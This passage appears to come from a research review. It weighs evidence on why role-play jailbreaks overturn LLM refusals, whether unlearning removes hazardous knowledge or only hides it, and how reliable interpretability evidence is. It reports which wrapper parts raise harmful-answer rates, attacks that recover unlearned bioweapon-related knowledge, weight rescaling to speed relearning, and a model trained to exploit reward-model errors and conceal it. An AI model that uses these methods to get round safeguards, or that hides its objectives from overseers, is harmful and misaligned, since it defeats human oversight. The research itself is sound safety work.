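| **Direct request** | Not compared | Reading near normal |

The missing cases are persona prompts that failed and direct requests that succeeded. Without them, the reading could reflect the kind of prompt, the outcome or both. If failed persona prompts gave an equally strong reading, the vector would reflect the framing and would not explain success. If successful direct requests also gave a strong reading, a strong reading might accompany any harmful answer. Failures should be easy to find, because even an 81 per cent success rate leaves 19 failures in every 100 attempts.

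Even if the table were filled in, there would still be a problem with where the activations were measured. Su and colleagues averaged them over the model's reply, and a harmful answer contains different words from a refusal. An "evil" vector might therefore be responding to those words after the model has already begun to comply. Measuring activations before the first word of the reply would avoid this. Su and colleagues describe their evidence from persona vectors as correlational.

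### Taking a role-play prompt apart

Testing the rival explanation based on task instructions requires a different experiment, one that adds or removes the character while keeping everything else the same. Chowdhury and colleagues came closest to this. They wrote four role-play wrappers, which cast the model as a threat analyst, a military intelligence colonel, a red-team operator (someone who simulates attacks to test defences) and a historical security analyst. They divided each wrapper into three parts: the persona and its assignment, the scenario around the request, and a suffix of ordinary instructions about the task, rules and format.

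The three parts can be combined in eight ways, from the bare request to the complete wrapper. The researchers tested all eight on the same harmful requests, and on harmless requests they wrote to match them in topic and form. The table gives average results on the harmful requests for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. The remaining replies were neither harmful nor refusals.

| Parts of the wrapper present | Harmful answers | Refusals |
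|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Telling these models to be someone else raised the rate of harmful answers by less than 4 percentage points on its own, while the scenario and suffix together raised it by about 52 points with no stated persona. But the persona had a larger effect when combined with one other part, raising the rate by 31 points when added to the scenario alone and by 24.5 when added to the suffix alone. Averaged over the four settings in which each part could be added, the persona contributed about 18 points, the scenario 27 and the suffix 31.

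Each part's effect depends on the others, so a single number for the persona's contribution is misleading. When the researchers included a fourth model, Qwen3 14B, adding the persona to the other two parts raised harmful answers by 12.4 points on average. This estimate is sensitive to scoring. The judges marked about 16 per cent of the replies as uncertain, and if all of those labels were wrong in the least favourable way, the persona's effect could be negative. The effects of adding the scenario to the suffix, and the suffix to the scenario, would still be positive.

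The results for harmless requests give some direct support to the explanation based on task instructions. When these requests were placed in the scenario and suffix of the military and red-team wrappers, 32 to 43 per cent of replies, depending on the model, contained harmful material that nobody had requested. An instruction to report on an adversary's tactics can evidently elicit attack content by itself. A harmful answer under such a wrapper therefore does not always mean that the model had been about to refuse and something stopped it.

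These results don't refute the persona explanation, for two reasons. First, a prompt can suggest a character without naming one. A scenario about a simulated attack, followed by a demand for an operational report, implies an author who writes such reports. Second, the four stated personas were all professionals, and Lu and colleagues found that analysts are among the characters close to the Assistant. The experiment may have changed the persona's job without moving the model far from its default character. Repeating the eight combinations with a villain in place of the analyst would be a fairer test, especially if the experimenters also recorded the model's position on the Assistant Axis.

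### Following harm to the start of the reply

Chowdhury and colleagues also measured what the wrappers did inside the network. They subtracted the average activation on the harmless requests from the average on the matching harmful ones, first without the wrapper and then with it, and compared the two differences:

score = (difference with wrapper · difference without wrapper) / (length of difference without wrapper)²

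A score of 1 means that the wrapped requests differ along the original direction as much as the plain ones did, and a score of 0 means that they no longer differ along it. The researchers calculated the score at the words of the request, where they call it harmfulness retention, and at the template tokens that introduce the reply, where they call it refusal transfer.

When role-play overturned a refusal on one of the two sets of requests, harmfulness retention in the late layers of the three models in the table was between 0.75 and 0.80, but refusal transfer was only 0.09 to 0.14. Refusal transfer was 0.26 to 0.30 when the model still refused despite the wrapper. The low transfer scores reflect a smaller difference as well as a change of direction. In Llama, the difference at the start of the reply shrank to 29 per cent of its original length, while the difference at the request kept almost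 all of its length.

This counts against the idea that these wrappers hide the harm. Part of the contrast follows from the architecture, since a suffix placed after the request cannot change the activations at the request. The persona and the opening of the scenario come before the request, so they could have changed those activations, but most of the difference remained.

The two scores are much less useful for distinguishing a weakened link from a change of persona. A willing character can recognise harm without refusing, which would also produce a strong signal at the request and a weak one at the reply. Under either explanation, the score at the start of the reply would also fall because an effective wrapper leaves the model about to answer both requests, when it would otherwise refuse one of them.

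The researchers then tried to restore the signal. They kept the wrapper in place and added the difference that had gone missing at the start of the reply back to the activations at a single layer. At the best settings, Llama again refused every request that the role-play had led it to answer. In one set of requests, Qwen2.5 refused 71 per cent of such requests under the academic wrapper and over 99 per cent under the other three wrappers. On the same set, Qwen3's refusal rate rose by 99 percentage points under the red-team wrapper but by only 0.2 under the military one.

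Repair shows that activations at the start of the reply can control refusal during role-play, but the high figures are probably somewhat too high. The researchers tested the repair on the same requests they used to compute it, and they reported the best result across many layers and strengths. For nearly all the models and wrappers, the best strength was between 1.5 and 3 times the missing difference, so the edit usually pushed the signal past its ordinary level. An edit that strong might cause refusals regardless of what the role-play had done to the signal.

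The researchers later built a set of edits using one group of requests and tested them on another. Each edit shifted the activations at the start of the reply towards their average when one part of the wrapper was missing. When no persona was present, undoing the scenario this way cut harmful answers by 13 to 72 points across the four models, and undoing the suffix cut them by 11 to 35. Undoing the persona in the complete wrapper cut them by 16 points in Gemma and 4 in Llama, and made almost no difference in the two Qwen models.

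The results in Qwen were near zero because, in the two wrappers used for these edits, adding the persona had lowered harmful answers in both Qwen models, in one case from 97.3 to 86.8 per cent, so there was no rise for the edit to reverse. The edits were also not specific to harm, since undoing the scenario in Gemma raised refusals of harmless requests by 87 points.

Chowdhury and colleagues then looked in Llama for the components responsible for the scenario's effect. Replacing the output of three attention heads with their output from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful answers by 56 points on the test requests. The researchers suspected that these heads distinguish acting out a scene from analysing it, which would have been close to a mechanism for role-play. Putting the heads' output from an "act out" prompt into an "analyse" prompt cut harmful answers by 44 to 59 points. But swaps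 between two differently worded "analyse" prompts also changed the number of harmful answers, so the heads may respond to the wording of the instruction as much as to the difference between acting and analysing.

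## Does recovering hidden knowledge show that it was never removed?

A model that gives correct instructions during a role-play must already have had that knowledge, unless the prompt supplied it. Training a model to refuse therefore leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, where an attacker can recover it. Developers use machine unlearning to try to remove specific knowledge from a trained model without training a new one. An attack that brings the knowledge back may have taught the model the facts again or supplied the answer, so recovery alone doesn't show that unlearning suppressed the knowledge rather than erased it, although researchers often conclude that it does.

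*BLADE* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method, retrained models on the same facts they had just unlearned, and this weakened the effect of both methods it attacked. A model that had never known the facts could also have learnt them from that training. Recovery was therefore likely whether the facts had been removed or only hidden, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Other tests give the model less information about the facts they try to recover.

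| Test | Could the test supply the answers? | What a model that never learnt them should do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the unlearned facts | Yes | Learn them |
| Retrain on other, independent facts | Only if the facts overlap | Keep guessing |
| Retrain on harmless text | Hardly | Keep guessing |
| Remove a direction from the activations | Hardly | Keep guessing |
| Put a passage containing the answer in the prompt | Yes | Answer correctly |

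### Retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a strict definition of removal, under which knowing the weights after unlearning should give no information about the answer. In symbols, if *Y* is the answer and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning, the mutual information *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) should be zero. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had fully unlearned the date should have ended up with weights that were not predictably different.

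Nobody can calculate this for a real network, so they approximated it with an attack. They had Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them (628 questions), and tested it on the remaining 157. They chose facts that reveal little about each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events. Retraining might undo a general habit of withholding such facts, but it should not teach the ones in the test. Their measure was

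recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The experiments covered three unlearning methods. One raises the model's error on the unwanted facts, one trains it on wrong answers, and one, called RMU, pushes its activations on the unwanted topic towards a random direction. For facts the model had learnt in pretraining, recovery rates were above 88 per cent with all three methods.

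The 88 per cent recovery rate overstates how much of the knowledge survived, because guessing on four-option questions already scores 25 per cent. If the original model scored 60 per cent, the unlearned model would score about 53 after retraining, regaining 28 of the 35 points above guessing, or about 80 per cent. This is still far more than a model that had lost the tested facts should regain from retraining on independent ones.

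The test can also suggest that knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger taught the model invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then had it unlearn them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it was below 35 per cent for the other two methods. As a control, they retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best score on the held-out ones was 31.2 per cent. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate under 35 per cent is about what real removal would produce. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be easier to erase than knowledge from pretraining, so unlearning tests that use invented facts can make a method look better than it is.

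The pretrained facts had no such control, because every available model had been trained on them. Unnoticed overlap between questions could explain some of the recovery of these facts, though it would take a lot of overlap to explain rates this high.

A low recovery rate is also weaker evidence than a high one. Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them by training only the second half, so the model certainly still contained the facts. Its accuracy fell from 98 to 35 per cent with suppression, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83, so the test detected the hidden knowledge. But they acknowledge that the test would probably miss knowledge if each fact were hidden in a different place, because recovering some facts would then not help recover the rest.

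### Ten harmless examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) gave the model even less to learn from in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They used Zephyr 7B, an open chat model that scored 64.4 per cent on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They compared RMU with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model away from unwanted answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which they used to train the model to prefer refusals. The table shows scores on the 1,273 biology questions.

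| Method | Before an attack | After retraining on ten harmless examples | After removing directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% |

The ten examples came from the material that unlearning was supposed to preserve. That material can include general biology, so calling the examples "unrelated" is slightly too strong, but ten examples could hardly teach a model the answers to more than a thousand questions.

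Removing directions is a cleaner test because it doesn't change the weights. For each layer, the researchers averaged the difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on hazardous questions, then removed that direction from the unlearned model's activations as it ran. One averaged vector per layer can't encode which of four options is right for each question, so the answers must have been in the weights, and RMU had blocked their use.

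The case against NPO is weaker because the test is flawed. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option on these biology questions gives a score of 46 per cent. An attack that restored only the ability to compare options could therefore lift a model from 30 to about 46 per cent without restoring any knowledge of biology. RMU's scores after the attacks are well above 46 per cent, but NPO's is 45.1 per cent. Łucki and colleagues saw signs of deeper unlearning in NPO, although NPO also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 58.1 to 52.1 per cent.

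### Models that never saw the material

The best reference for knowledge that is truly absent is a model whose developers kept the material out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For their strictest version, they dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed over 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. They then retrained the finished models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred.

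Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations on harmful material. The same retraining did not improve knowledge of biological threats at all in models pretrained on filtered data. The Wikipedia text did not teach either kind of model the answers, so the recovery in the circuit-broken models is good evidence that they had kept that knowledge.

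The filtered models did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, so an attack can succeed on a model that has no knowledge to recover. The circuit-broken models resisted this attack. They had also scored lower than the filtered models on multiple-choice questions before any attack, so a lower score doesn't show that less knowledge is left.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared suppressed knowledge with absent knowledge in models that behaved almost identically. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two students to reproduce the English-only model's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students came to match the English-only model closely in both languages. When both were retrained on Korean,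 the student that had started from the bilingual model's weights learnt it much faster, while the other learnt at about the same rate as the English-only model. The researchers found the same pattern in arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the skills to forget.

The two students could not have been distinguished by their behaviour alone. The teacher provides a baseline for how fast a model learns Korean from nothing. One remedy the experiment suggests is to unlearn first and then train a fresh network on the unlearned model's outputs. Across three unlearning methods, the fresh networks relearned the removed knowledge more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

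Other recent methods try to make removal last without training a completely fresh network. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that ordinary unlearning mostly changes activations along their dominant components, the directions in which they vary most, and that retraining easily reverses those changes. It finds that changes along minor components largely survive retraining, though these may suppress the knowledge in a way that is harder to undo rather than remove it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines unwanted knowledge to chosen weights during pretraining, so that developers can delete them afterwards. If little of the knowledge spread to other weights, this gives a reason to expect that it is gone that doesn't depend on any attack failing.

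### Is slow relearning a sign of absence?

Two studies from late 2026 show why relearning speed is an unreliable measure of how much knowledge is left, although the experiment with Korean seems to suggest otherwise.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pretrained models on data with most medical text filtered out. For some models, they also interrupted training every 50 steps to raise the model's error on a sample of the removed text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. At about a billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while the one with active suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. Only the slower model had been trained on the removed text, in the steps that raised its error. Relearning can therefore be slow because training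 made a subject hard to learn, or fast because related material got past the filter.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, changed the relearning speed of the *Deep Ignorance* models without changing what they computed. An attention head compares tokens by multiplying a query vector *q* by a key vector *k*. If an experimenter multiplies all the weights that produce queries by 8 and divides those that produce keys by 8, the result is the same:

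(8*q*) · (*k*/8) = *q* · *k*

The model's outputs stay the same, but training now moves the two sets of weights by different amounts. The table shows average accuracy on WMDP biology questions after 293 training updates.

| Model | Questions used in retraining | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, queries multiplied by 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
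| Unfiltered, queries divided by 24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On the questions used in retraining, the rescaled filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may do little to slow an attacker who rescales the weights. This is a serious objection to using relearning speed as a security guarantee, since anyone with the weights can rescale them in a single pass.

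This objection is weaker against the claim that the filtered model lacked the knowledge. A model can memorise the questions it trains on whether or not it knew the answers before. On held-out questions the unfiltered model was still 6 points ahead, but that gap is uncertain, with three runs each and standard deviations of 2 to 5 points. A fair comparison would give each model whichever scaling lets it relearn fastest, then test facts that the retraining could not have taught. The objection also applies less to the result with Wikipedia text, because rescaling would not add the missing biology to the training text.

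Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look for retained knowledge without an attack. They take a question about a subject, remove the identifying names, and subtract the model's activations on the anonymous version from those on the original. In all ten models they tested, these differences pointed in similar directions for questions about Harry Potter but were scattered for questions about invented authors. This may reflect what the models know, or it may arise because the Harry Potter questions concern a single fictional world and the others concern separate people. After unlearning, greater scatter was associated with less recovery of the knowledge when the attacker put examples in the prompt (rank correlation about −0.5), but the direction of this relationship depended on the attack. The measure can't yet replace a comparison with a model that never learnt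 the subject.

### Toxic components that training left in place

Researchers can sometimes check directly whether training removed a component. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, did this for toxic language in GPT-2 medium. A feed-forward layer in this model adds up many fixed vectors, each multiplied by a strength that depends on the input:

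output = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + …, where *mᵢ* = σ(*kᵢ* · *x*)

Here *x* is the residual stream, *kᵢ* is a "key" that determines when the vector *vᵢ* switches on, and σ is a fixed function that keeps the strength of *vᵢ* near zero unless *kᵢ* · *x* is positive. The researchers found vectors that promoted insults and obscenities, and showed that subtracting one of them from the residual stream made the output less toxic.

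They then used DPO to train the model to prefer inoffensive text. Its average toxicity on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet the toxic vectors had hardly changed. Every set of weights they compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its original. Many small changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream so it activated the toxic vectors less. They concluded that the model had learnt to bypass the toxic components. To confirm this, they multiplied the keys of seven toxic vectors by ten, and toxicity rose to 0.458.

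The comparison of weights is better evidence than the attack that the components survived, since amplifying vectors that promote obscenities might make almost any model obscene. The closeness of the two toxicity scores, 0.458 and 0.453, does not show that the toxicity returned through the original mechanism.

Later work confirmed that the toxic components remain after DPO, but found that bypassing them is only a small part of how DPO works. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Andrew Lee from the first study, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. Again the vectors barely changed. But setting only the toxic neurons to their activity after DPO achieved just 2.5 to 24 per cent of the full reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons, including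 many that promote the opposite of toxic language. Setting four broad groups of neurons to their activity after DPO reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, and more in two models.

Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, accept that such training leaves harmful directions readable in the activations. They train a model until a second network can no longer tell its activations on toxic text from those on harmless text. They report that the resulting model resists retraining, whether on ten toxic examples or a thousand harmless ones. Retraining on harmless examples is the better test of removal, because toxic examples could teach the behaviour again.

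### Secrets that models keep

Unlearning experiments start with a model known to have certain knowledge. Researchers can also train a model to know something and deny it, then compare what an attack recovers with what they taught it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on documents about fictional research into reward models, which score replies during training. The documents described errors in this scoring, such as scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the errors and not to reveal that it was doing so.

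When writing as the Assistant, the model would not disclose which errors it exploited, but it sometimes did when the researchers had it write the user's side of the conversation. The attack did not supply the fictional errors, and a model that had not been trained on the documents would have been very unlikely to invent the same ones. The information was therefore available to the network when it wrote as the user, and the secrecy training had mainly changed what it wrote as the Assistant.

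This does not show that the Assistant was pursuing the hidden objective, because a model that had only read the documents might write the same things in the user's voice. Better evidence for the objective is that the model also exploited errors it had read about but was never trained to exploit.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, failed. Sparse autoencoder features helped by linking the model's odd habits to text about reward models, a connection that its answers did not reveal. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so their success doesn't show how much interpretability would have achieved alone.

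Later studies compared the methods more directly. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its training data nor its prompt. Both prompting and interpretability recovered the word. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested three kinds of secret, including one in which the model acted on the knowledge that its user was female but denied knowing this. Prefills worked best in every setting. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which reads a middle layer's activations as if they were about to produce a word, also consistently helped an automated investigator.

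If an attacker starts a reply with a statement about the user's gender and leaves the last word open, a model with no secret will be right about half the time. A prefill attack therefore needs its own control. Running the same prefill on a model without the secret would show how much of the attack's success comes from guessing.

Models can also conceal knowledge without an experimenter training them to do so. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used Qwen3 models, whose training led them to conceal facts they knew about politically sensitive topics. Prefills, worked examples in the prompt and fine-tuning for honesty were the most effective ways to elicit correct facts. The worked examples and the fine-tuning could in principle teach the models some of those facts, so the test must use facts that the prompt or training examples do not reveal, as in Deeb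 and Roger's check for unlearning.

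## How far can interpretability settle the matter?

The strongest evidence about attacks so far has come from interpretability, research that tries to explain the computations inside a network. But several mechanisms may fit this internal evidence equally well, just as they may fit a successful attack. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this with a tiny network. The input X is either 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it. The output is "A or B", which is 1 if at least one node is 1, so it always equals the input.

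If an experimenter removes A by setting it to 0, B still copies the input, so the output stays the same. Removing only B also changes nothing. Someone who tested the nodes one at a time might conclude that neither matters, although removing both would fix the output at 0.

Researchers often test a proposed circuit (a subset of a network's components and connections) by removing everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour persists. By this test, A and B are each a perfect explanation on their own. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size and swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

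The redundancy becomes visible when the experimenter forces one node to 1 while the input is 0.

| Proposed circuit | Correct on ordinary inputs? | Predicted output if X = 0 and A is forced to 1 | Predicted output if X = 0 and B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | Only when X = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real network outputs 1 in both cases, so only the circuit with both nodes is right. Refusal could have the same structure. If a model can refuse through either of two pathways, an attack that disables only one will fail, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the disabled pathway plays no part in refusal. The experimenter in the example knew where both pathways were, but in a large network a second pathway may operate only on some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which intervention will expose it.

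### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Of its possible circuits, 85 reproduced the behaviour perfectly on their own. The researchers found an average of 536 consistent ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates.

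They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they patched those neurons and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

The number of circuits may exaggerate the problem, since adding an idle neuron to a perfect circuit can produce another perfect circuit. The success of both algorithms is more serious, because patching did not distinguish between two different accounts of the computation, even though this kind of intervention exposed the redundancy in the two-node example.

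Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, so spare capacity may be part of the cause. A language model has far more components but also performs far more tasks, so we can't predict from these trends how many explanations it would have.

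### Redundancy in language models

Pretrained language models can also have several circuits for one task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the name-completion task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (choosing "Mary" over "John"). They found two circuits in GPT-2 that each chose the right name every time when run alone. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96. Their search penalised overlap, so the result shows that such pairs exist, but not that an ordinary search would often find them.

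*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found redundancy within much smaller groups of neurons. Yavuz gave three small models questions that take two steps. One question, about *The Lion King*, has the answer "Scar" but requires the model to identify Simba first. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from a simpler question about Simba often made the model prefer "Simba". The same method changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases across the three models. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons in each case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer.

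### One model, thousands of defensible analyses

If a model contains several adequate circuits, the one that researchers report may depend on how they searched. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured this on GPT-2 small with the same name-completion task. The study varied seven choices, including the search method, how components were removed and how success was measured, using only settings from published software. It then applied a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short claim about how many components the behaviour involved and whether it arose mainly in early, middle or late layers.

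Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a claim. Two claims picked at random disagreed 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common claim placed the behaviour in many components, mainly early layers, and the second most common placed it in a few components, mainly late layers. When the measure of success, the most influential setting, was held fixed, 59.4 per cent of pairs still disagreed.

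Some of this disagreement was only about circuit size. When Mahale dropped size from the claim and compared circuits with equal numbers of connections, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1 per cent. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2 per cent of the time, so the searches had found something about the model, but not enough to give a stable answer.

Different circuits can also be different samples of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a token-copying task, changing only how common the tokens were. The circuits looked different, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. A shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. The tests could detect a real difference, since they did so in small networks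 the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules.

Mahale argues that a shared mechanism can't explain the disagreement in GPT-2, because pairs of circuits agreed hardly more often than chance about which examples they got right. But the circuits' accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 per cent depending on their size, and in about a third of the successful combinations, the selected circuits had only ten connections. A circuit that chooses the right name about half the time does not explain how the model does the task, so its disagreement with other circuits is little evidence about the mechanism.

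### Information that the network does not use

Probes can also find patterns that training did not put there. In a similar case from 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. When they used standard statistics without correcting for the number of places tested, they found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

The equivalent for a neural network is to run the same analysis on a copy with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports such a test on BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes at every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes trained on 100 randomised versions of BERT. The words of a review carry information about its sentiment, and some of that information survives a pass through random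 layers.

Other probes passed the test at some layers. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random networks, and probes for the locations of places did better on the final layers of a small Pythia model. Probes for harmful requests need the same comparison, because a probe may be able to detect a word such as "bomb" even in a random network.

Beating a random network shows that training made the information easier to read, but not that later layers use it. Researchers can test whether they do by removing the information, though this can also mislead. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3 0.6B that seemed to help it answer questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for new questions. But when Yavuz replaced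 the neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals, the preference hardly changed.

The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital. The model depended on a roughly constant signal, which zeroing removed. The control with random neurons could not reveal this, because it tested whether these neurons mattered, not what they represented. Someone who zeroes a supposed harm feature and sees refusals disappear should therefore also set the feature to its value on a different harmful request, and then to its value on a harmless one. If the feature represents harm in general, the model should still refuse in the first case and comply in the second.

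Internal readings can also be manipulated deliberately, for instance by altering an input so that the explanation changes while the output stays the same.

### Patches that open an unused path

Instead of replacing whole neurons, researchers often patch a single direction, which they may find by training it to change the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work through a path that the network does not normally use. Their simplest example has one input *x* and three hidden units:

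hidden units = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

The network copies its input to its output through the third unit. The first unit also holds the input but has no effect on the output. The second unit could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would have given the same output. The patch took information from a unit that the output ignores and used it to activate a unit that is normally inactive, so its success does not show how the network computes its answer.

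Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. They trained a direction in one feed-forward layer to reverse the model's choice of name. Patching that direction removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, but patching the entire layer increased the preference by 8 per cent. When they dropped the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent.

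In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the patch changed the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they regarded as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the choice of name, so a large shift from one component matters even if it seldom changes the answer.

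Wu and colleagues also argued that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, they dropped the ignored part of the third unit's direction and found that the patch moved the output from 1 to only 1.8. But this figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. If the vector is rescaled to length one, as an ordinary patch requires, the patch moves the output to 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

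Their objection to another experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair, so the direction might do no more than produce the other fact's answer. Testing it on new facts would show whether it had captured anything more general.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that if a change is small enough for the network to respond almost linearly, the effects of its perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In GPT-2's feed-forward layer, the learned direction contributed 46.7 points and the whole layer −8, so if the result holds there, everything else in the layer contributed about −55.

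Training a direction to have the largest possible effect favours components that the rest of the state would normally counteract. In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction to change the model's judgement of a film review, and patched it into the last state before the output. Patching the direction had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of patching the entire state. When they trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect is therefore not by itself better evidence that a direction represents the concept. The same comparison would be useful for refusal directions found by gradient descent.

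### Editing a fact and locating it

A successful change to a model's weights can be just as ambiguous. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits to a fact work best where the model seems to store it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and located each one with a method called causal tracing. For a fact such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, they added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time to see which layers made it answer correctly again. They then edited the weights at different layers to make the model give a false answer.

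Edits at layer 6 achieved 99 per cent of the largest possible increase in the false answer's probability, and edits at every other layer tested except the last achieved more than 96 per cent. At layer 6, success had a slight negative correlation with the tracing result (−0.13). After Hase and colleagues accounted for which layer they had edited, the tracing result explained only another 0.1 per cent of the variation in success.

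The edit was therefore almost certain to succeed whether or not tracing had placed the fact in that layer, so its success has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Makelov and colleagues suggest this is because such an edit is nearly equivalent to patching one direction, which can work through a path the model does not normally use. Tracing may also be part of the problem, because it finds where restoring activations is enough to recover the answer, and the weights may store the fact elsewhere. An attack that changes the weights of one layer can likewise stop a model from refusing even if refusal normally depends on other layers.

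### What internal evidence can do that attacks cannot

Despite these problems, internal evidence is still stronger than behavioural evidence. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two networks that give the same outputs for the same inputs, although one has feedback loops and the other is a simple chain. Inputs and outputs alone give a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so they favour neither network, however many trials an experimenter runs. Recording one internal unit, even with a sensor that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, gave expected odds of 20 to 1 for the true network after about 17 trials.

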